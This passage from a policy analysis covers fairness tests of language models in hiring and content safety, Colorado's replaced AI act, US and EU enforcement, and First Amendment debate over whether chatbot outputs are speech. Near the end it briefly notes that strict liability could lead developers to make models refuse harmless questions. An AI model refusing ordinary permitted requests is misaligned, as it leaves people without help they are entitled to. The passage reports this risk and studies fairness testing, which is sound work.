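In the experiment closest to discrimination law, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 250 résumés for a social worker's job. The researchers made four copies of each, identical except for a name and email address that suggested a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. Five small language models summarised the résumés. The researchers scored each summary with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much of a reference summary's wording the summary reproduces. Every model's average scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other. Llama-2-7B scored highest overall, so a company could have chosen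 it and used its similar scores across groups to report that it was fair.

Another language model then played a hiring manager, reading the summaries and deciding whom to interview. The simulated manager chose white applicants at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic ones when it used Llama-2-7B's summaries, although the résumés were the same. The largest gap with Gemma-2-2B's summaries was under 2%. When Llama-2-7B wrote its summaries without seeing a name and the researchers added names afterwards, the manager was much less biased, so most of the bias came from the summaries.

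Two summaries by the model Qwen-2 show a difference in treatment that ROUGE did not capture. The summary for "John Harris" was 1,009 characters long and credited him with excellent interpersonal skills, while the one for "Diego Hernandez" was 733 characters long and credited him only with strong ones. Diego's summary had the higher ROUGE score, 0.42 against 0.33, but only John got an interview. Had the company used measures better suited to the job, such as the summary's tone, its length and its mentions of emotional intelligence and reliability, it would have favoured Gemma-2-2B.

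The models were small and the manager was simulated, so the 5% figure isn't an estimate of bias in real hiring. A gap of that size would also normally pass the four-fifths test. Karvonen and Marks, who removed bias by editing models' activations, had found the opposite gaps, in favour of Black applicants and women. Nobody can assume which group a given system will favour, which is a good reason to test each one as its users have set it up.

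The other three experiments concern offensive or sexualised output. In each, one change to the test altered which model or setting looked fair:

| What the researchers changed | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote provocative questions about women | Across seven question-writing models, Llama3-8B looked the worst of four chatbots overall | With questions from Mistral-7B alone, Llama3-8B looked the best |
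| The conversation before a provocative question about gay people | With no earlier conversation, Gemma-2-2B looked worse than Gemma-2-9B | After exchanges about maths or health, Gemma-2-9B looked consistently worse |
| A setting that users of an image generator can adjust | At 3, pictures of white, Asian, Latina and Black women had similar scores for sexual content | From 7 upwards, pictures of Latina women scored far higher than the rest |

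A developer who could choose the question-writing model could therefore pass the test with the worst of the four chatbots, perhaps without realising it. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several methods together and publishing the prompts and code. A law that required a test for offensive output would have to set these conditions, much as a law on weapon recipes has to specify how hard testers may try to obtain them.

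Testers of decision-making software have an advantage they rarely have with human managers, because they can submit the same application again under another name. A tester would need about 1,560 real applicants in each group, more than many employers see in a year, to reliably detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 45%. Using identical applications removes the other differences between applicants, so the tester needs far fewer of them. But by changing names, a tester learns only how the software responds to names. A tool that marks down anyone with a career gap could pass this test and still reject more mothers than fathers, so the tester also needs to check the results for real applicants.

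### Colorado's two laws

Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered software used in important decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare. It required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also required deployers to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems, and companies to report to the state's attorney general. The duty to avoid discrimination concerned results, while much of the rest of the act consisted of management rules. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

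The act never took effect in that form. *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McDermott, describes how quickly it collapsed that spring. xAI sued in federal court on 9 April, partly on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. An executive order from December 2025 had told the department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. The department argued, among other things, that the act forced companies to take race and sex into account. This argument resembles Bartlett and colleagues' objection to adjusting results, although the act didn't tell companies to use quotas.

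On 27 April, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado. The state would not enforce the act or investigate violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI would wait to file its full request until the state had adopted final rules under the act or a replacement. Both sides had asked for the halt, and the judge didn't decide whether the act was constitutional, though news reports often say that the court blocked the law.

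Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must finish the detailed rules by then. It drops the impact assessments and the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision. Someone who gets a bad result is entitled to a plain description of the technology's role within 30 days, can correct wrong personal data, and can in some cases ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Developers must still give deployers documents on a system's intended uses, limits and categories of training data.

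EPIC, a privacy group that favours stronger state laws, points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new act exempts many of the industries likely to use such software. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and for the first three years companies will get 60 days to fix an alleged violation before the state acts. EPIC thinks the changes may leave xAI with little or nothing to sue over, but McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new act too.

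The new rights will help people who were rejected because of a mistake, such as being assigned the debt of someone with the same name, but they are poorly suited to finding discrimination. Each of the 60 women rejected by the employer's software could receive a notice, an accurate explanation and a human review without anyone learning that the software had selected 60 men. Rejected people may at least learn from the notices that software was involved, which could prompt some of them to compare results or complain under older discrimination laws.

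### Federal enforcement and the European timetable

Those older laws remain in force, but the federal government has become much less willing to use them against unintended discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, later told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone.

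Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Rejected applicants can still sue, though they have to gather the evidence and pay for the statistical analysis themselves. They may be able to sue the software's maker as well as the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a man whom many employers had rejected could pursue a discrimination claim against the company that supplied their screening software.

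The European Union relies more on checks before and during use. Its AI Act classes software for hiring and for judging creditworthiness as high-risk, so developers must test it before sale and monitor it afterwards. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

The EU's act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need it to find and correct bias. Any test of results depends on such data. American mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race and sex, which is why Gillis could run her simulation on mortgages. For most other loans, federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking, so a lender that wants to check its results has to guess each borrower's race from details such as surname and address.

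## Whether the US Constitution allows rules on outputs

xAI's suit against Colorado produced no ruling on free speech, but a developer could raise the same objection to almost any rule on outputs. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and it binds the states as well as Congress. If courts treat a model's outputs as protected speech, the most direct way to regulate a dangerous model is also the easiest to strike down. Legislators might then have to rely on chip limits, disclosure or the punishment of users, even where those work less well. Other countries apply different speech law, and many allow restrictions that American courts would reject.

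### How much justification a court demands

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding general test, when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no narrower law would serve that interest. The law professor Adam Winkler found in 2006 that about 30% of laws survived this test in the federal courts.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech only indirectly. The government needs an important interest, and the law must reasonably fit that interest and leave people other ways to communicate. Salib illustrates the difference between indirect and direct burdens with a punk band. A noise limit may spoil the band's evening concert, but the band can still play in the daytime or turn down its amplifiers. A ban on punk rock would stop the band from playing its music at any time or volume.

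*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) set a separate test for speech that encourages crime. The government can punish such speech only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and the words are likely to cause it. Salib doubts that AI safety rules could pass this test, because nobody intends a model's dangerous answer and tests before release take place long before any attack is imminent.

Strict scrutiny would be easier to satisfy, but it would threaten his buffer zone of less dangerous outputs. A court might accept a ban on recipes for VX and then ask why the state also needs to penalise advice on making rat poison.

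### Whether anyone speaks through a model

Salib argues that an output is protected speech only if somebody with speech rights uses it to communicate. He considers everyone who might be that speaker and concludes that none of them qualifies.

The developer is the most plausible speaker. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech because they communicate ideas from designers to players. The designer of *Papers, Please*, for example, made the player a border guard in a totalitarian state to say something about evil. But the developer of a general-purpose model isn't trying to say anything in particular. Salib compares the developer to a parent, who isn't the one speaking when a child talks.

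Users don't speak through the answers either, in his view, because they ask to get something they hadn't already thought of. The model has no constitutional rights, and neither do most people outside the United States. Finally, if none of the people who make up a company is speaking, the company can't claim the output as its own speech, because the Supreme Court protects corporate speech only to protect those people.

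The law professor Eugene Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, disagrees about the developer. He argues, as he did with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson in 2023, that companies choose training data, fine-tune models and build safeguards according to their own preferences, much as a publisher sets a newspaper's direction without dictating each story. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, gives the example of Google's image generator, which drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. The public blamed Google, which promptly changed the system. Barthold also relies on a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade, even though they hadn't written the marchers' messages.

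These examples show that some outputs reflect a developer's views, but the outputs that a safety law would ban mostly don't. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes, so if a model provides one anyway, the recipe is hardly OpenAI's message. The developer's claim is much stronger against a law that dictates how a chatbot must discuss abortion. It is also stronger for a company that deliberately sells an "uncensored" model, though even that company probably has no particular recipe in mind.

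### The right to hear what a machine produces

Volokh thinks the strongest reason to protect outputs is that people may want to read them, even if nobody speaks through the model. Americans have a right to read Aristotle, for example, though he has no constitutional rights himself. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Barthold concludes from such cases that the source of a text doesn't matter, because citizens are entitled to read it and judge it for themselves.

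Salib accepts that listeners have rights, but he thinks they are weak when the speaker has none. He relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak and the government refused him entry under a law aimed at advocates of communism. The Supreme Court recognised the academics' interest in hearing him but required only a legitimate and genuine reason for keeping him out. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), it allowed California to ban journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face, because such interviews had turned some prisoners into celebrities and caused disciplinary trouble. If AI outputs resemble the Belgian's or the prisoners' speech, preventing a chemical attack is easily a good enough reason to restrict them.

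Cass Sunstein, another law professor, thinks *Kleindienst* depended on the government's unusual power over immigration. Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case about a foreigner accused of communist sympathies. The court protected this man, who had speech rights because he already lived in the United States. That is a good reply about immigration, but a similar difficulty remains with *Pell*, because courts also defer to prison officials for reasons unrelated to listeners. And neither *Kleindienst* nor *Pell* stopped anyone from reading a text, since the academics could read the Belgian's books and reporters could write to prisoners.

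*Lamont* concerned a text, which makes it the closest precedent to a ban on written outputs. Salib distinguishes it, arguing that the card forced people to identify themselves as readers of propaganda. Barthold treats it as a straightforward case about the right to read, and calls *Kleindienst* "a wash". A judge could reasonably follow either of them, so it would be rash to draft a safety law that is constitutional only if *Kleindienst* applies.

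### Outputs as tools

People also use models to correct their grammar, find a better word or plan an essay. Salib suggests treating outputs used this way as tools for speech, like loudspeakers, and giving them intermediate protection. Volokh compares models to cameras. Courts protect people who film the police because those people can later show the recording to others. Both agree that a user who edits and publishes a draft is speaking at that point, but they disagree about how much protection the tool deserves before then.

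A ban on weapon recipes depends on what the output says, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that depend on content. Salib argues that such a ban could avoid strict scrutiny, citing *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which a city confined adult cinemas to certain districts. Officials had to know what a cinema showed to apply the rule, but the Supreme Court used a less strict test because the city aimed to prevent crime, not to suppress ideas. The comparison is that a ban on weapon recipes also aims to prevent harm, in this case deaths.

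The comparison with *Renton* has two weaknesses. First, the Supreme Court has since said that a listener's reaction to speech doesn't count as the kind of side effect that justified the zoning rule, and a recipe is dangerous because of what a reader learns from it. Second, in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the court applied strict scrutiny to a law that sorted signs by subject, even though the town did not intend to censor anyone. Salib can reply that these limits concern protected speech and that outputs are only tools for producing it. But then the argument from *Renton* works only for a judge who already agrees that a model's outputs are not anyone's speech.

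### Who has to prove that a person wrote it

In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Lawfare, 2026), Branum raises the practical objection that if the Constitution protects human words but not machine words, someone has to prove which is which.

Suppose a state requires a label on election advocacy written by machines but not on the same words written by people. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing posts the volunteer has never seen. The state's power to require a label on those posts depends on whether the original instruction makes them the volunteer's own. If the evidence is unclear, it also depends on whether the state or the volunteer has the burden of proof.

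Software can't reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a post. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of AI text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and researchers have found that such tools are especially likely to misjudge people writing in a second language. On a site with ten million human posts a day, a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would make 100,000 mistakes daily. A platform could instead check that each account belongs to a real person, but that person could still paste in text that a model wrote.

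Branum fears that a state might require everyone to verify their identity before posting, and then defend the burden on human speakers as a side effect of regulating machines that the First Amendment doesn't protect. That would threaten anonymous speech, which the Supreme Court has long protected.

This objection is much stronger against a general doctrine that AI text isn't speech than against safety rules for developers. Branum accepts that the problem doesn't arise when a law regulates a known chatbot provider. For example, a regulator who tests OpenAI's model before release already knows that the model produced the answers. Courts could therefore uphold such a test without deciding whether AI-written posts in general are speech. Branum wants courts to ask whose rights each law burdens and whether the burden is justified.

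### What courts have decided so far

No appeals court has given a reasoned answer to whether a chatbot's output is speech. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of Sewell Setzer III sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in conversations with an AI character, killed himself. The company compared the conversations to those with video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

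On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the suit. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it, as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page from a free speech group, calls the analysis cursory. The decision left open whether the output is speech, though press reports often treat it as a defeat for AI speech rights, and as a trial judge's ruling it doesn't bind other courts.

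Judge Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about how social media companies choose which posts to show. Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. Three other justices raised similar doubts, so four of the nine have questioned this, but none of them was deciding a case about chatbots. The majority in *Moody* said that a platform's selection of posts is protected editorial activity, which supports Barthold's position.

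A Minnesota law that clearly regulates outputs has brought the dispute closer to a decision. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Civil penalties can reach $500,000. xAI sued three days before the law took effect.

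The trial judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and didn't consider whether the law was constitutional. On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended it while xAI appeals. This is mildly encouraging for xAI, because courts usually consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such an order, but Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was a single sentence without reasons.

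The law's drafting may matter more than any theory of AI speech. The law applies even when the person in the picture consents. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) explains that a woman who asked xAI's chatbot to put her own photo in a bikini might cause a violation. In 2020, Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's older law against sharing intimate images under strict scrutiny. That law required proof that the person hadn't consented and that the sharer acted intentionally, and it exempted uses such as journalism. A rule on outputs can therefore be struck down because it is carelessly drafted, even if a better version would survive strict scrutiny.

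In a pending Florida case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked the court to reject a free speech defence. In August, a California judge declined to block a state law on personalised feeds for children. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge considered such feeds a "mirror" of users' interests and not free speech. A chatbot's answer also responds to its user, but it contains new sentences, so it is only partly comparable to a feed.

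Developers can lose lawsuits even if outputs are protected speech, because the First Amendment has exceptions. Volokh thinks the defamation exception covers chatbots. A public figure suing for defamation normally has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. An AI company usually knows nothing about a particular answer, but if someone reports a falsehood and the company lets the model repeat it, knowledge or recklessness becomes much easier to prove. Making developers pay for every bad answer, regardless of fault, would be constitutionally riskier. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court refused to let a city punish booksellers for obscene books whose contents they didn't know, because booksellers would then stock only what they had inspected. Developers would have a similar reason to make their models refuse harmless questions.

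### Three possible bans

The choice between these theories matters more for some laws than for others. Here is how three simple bans would probably fare:

| The law forbids a model to produce | If outputs are not protected speech | If outputs are protected speech |
|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for listed chemical and biological weapons | Almost certainly valid | A narrow version could survive |
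| Working exploits for software flaws | Probably valid | A broad version would probably fail |
| Bigoted text | Uncertain | Almost certainly invalid |

The ban on weapon instructions is the most likely to be upheld because the government has such a strong reason for it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even about peaceful activities. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But both cases involved people who had chosen what to say, unlike a developer whose filter failed. The publisher had even conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended murderers to use the book.

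A ban on outputs is also harder to defend when the information is already public, because a court would want to know what the ban achieves. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act excludes publicly accessible information, which weakens it as a safety measure but would make it easier to defend in court.

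A ban on working exploits is harder to justify because many honest people need them. Under strict scrutiny, a state would have to explain why it couldn't exempt approved defenders, as OpenAI already does. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a law can't burden much more speech than it needs to. On the other hand, an exploit is also a working program. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that computer code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs because the order targeted what the program did rather than the information it conveyed.

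That reasoning applies especially well to agents. When an agent sends commands to a company's server, usually nobody is reading them for ideas, so Barthold's argument about readers hardly applies. A law against letting agents break into computers without permission would be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a law against writing exploit code for a person to study.

Salib concedes that bigoted text is the hardest problem. The Supreme Court objects most strongly to laws that punish a viewpoint. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), it struck down a ban on racist "fighting words", meaning insults likely to provoke violence, even though the state may ban fighting words in general. In *Kleindienst*, the Court upheld a rule aimed at communists, so that case might support a rule aimed at racist outputs. But Salib thinks the case's immigration setting may have mattered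 on this point, and considers the result uncertain.

He is more hopeful about *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), in which the court allowed longer sentences for crimes motivated by bias. But *Mitchell* involved a beating, and a paragraph of abuse is much closer to speech. The case is a much better fit for a model that rejects job applicants because of their race. Barthold also accepts that a state may ban the use of a language model for racially discriminatory hiring, and notes that this is already illegal.

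Salib advises regulators to write broader rules, such as a ban on all threats or a general duty of fairness and accuracy. Such rules would cover much racial injustice without singling out a viewpoint. They would still allow a calm essay arguing that one race is inferior, which is probably unavoidable, because a government that could ban that essay could also ban one in favour of diversity programmes. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Barthold thinks the order may be constitutional because it concerns the government's own purchases, but asks readers to imagine the same rule applied to every model.

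### Bans on release

If outputs are protected speech, a law that stops a model's release can also be challenged as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that blocks speech before anyone has heard it. Courts are especially suspicious of these. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to license films in advance only if the censor had to justify each ban and a court could rule on it quickly.

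The FRONTIER Act's hearings would partly meet that standard, but a court might find its 45-day provisional suspensions too long a restriction on speech. The government would reply that it was suspending a dangerous machine, not a message. That argument is persuasive for a model that can take over a computer network, but less so for a chatbot that only writes text. Testing a model without the power to block it would raise fewer problems, because nobody would lose access to its answers during the test.

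### How exposed the other kinds of rule are

Limits on computing power are among the rules least likely to be struck down, since a threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies whatever the model writes. A developer might still argue that singling out AI chips burdens a tool for speech, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. A government that could show a real danger would have a good reply to that argument, since the tax had no comparable purpose.

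Rules on training data may be almost as open to constitutional challenge as rules on outputs. A law requiring developers to leave out certain virology papers would select those papers by their content, and Barthold regards the selection of training data as an editorial choice. Salib's argument would help the state less here, because human scientists with full speech rights wrote the papers. The state could reply that everyone remains free to read and publish them. A law that stopped laboratories from sharing their own results would be harder to defend, though the state can attach conditions to research it funds.

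Laws that require disclosure also burden companies' rights, because they compel companies to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business state plain facts, but less tolerant of laws that make it give opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. California's training data law, which xAI is challenging, mostly requires facts, as would a duty to publish the score from a fixed test. An assessment of catastrophic risk is closer to opinion, so a duty to publish one is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, although the subject is less political than hate speech.

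Rules on internals raise the question of whether a model's weights are speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That argument is weaker for weights, which no person wrote and nobody can read as an explanation. A researcher who publishes weights may still be sharing a scientific result, so courts would probably apply some First Amendment scrutiny to a ban on publishing them. Requiring a developer to run a probe is less of a problem if the probe only raises an alarm. If the law also requires the developer to block whatever the probe flags, it becomes a rule on outputs.

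Punishing users for what they do is the constitutionally safest option. Fraud can be punished even when it consists of words, and hacking is a crime no matter who wrote the code. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that, under the federal hacking law, a person does the "accessing", not an AI agent. Techdirt notes that the ruling leaves open which person that is.

Identity checks on users are more vulnerable because they burden people who have done nothing wrong. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires adults to prove their age before visiting certain sexual websites. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because children have no right to the material. A state could defend identity checks for detailed help with pathogens in a similar way if it persuaded a court that the public has no right to that help. Checks on everyone who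 wants to ask a chatbot about politics would be much harder to defend, and would resemble the post office's former requirement that Americans return a card before they could read propaganda.
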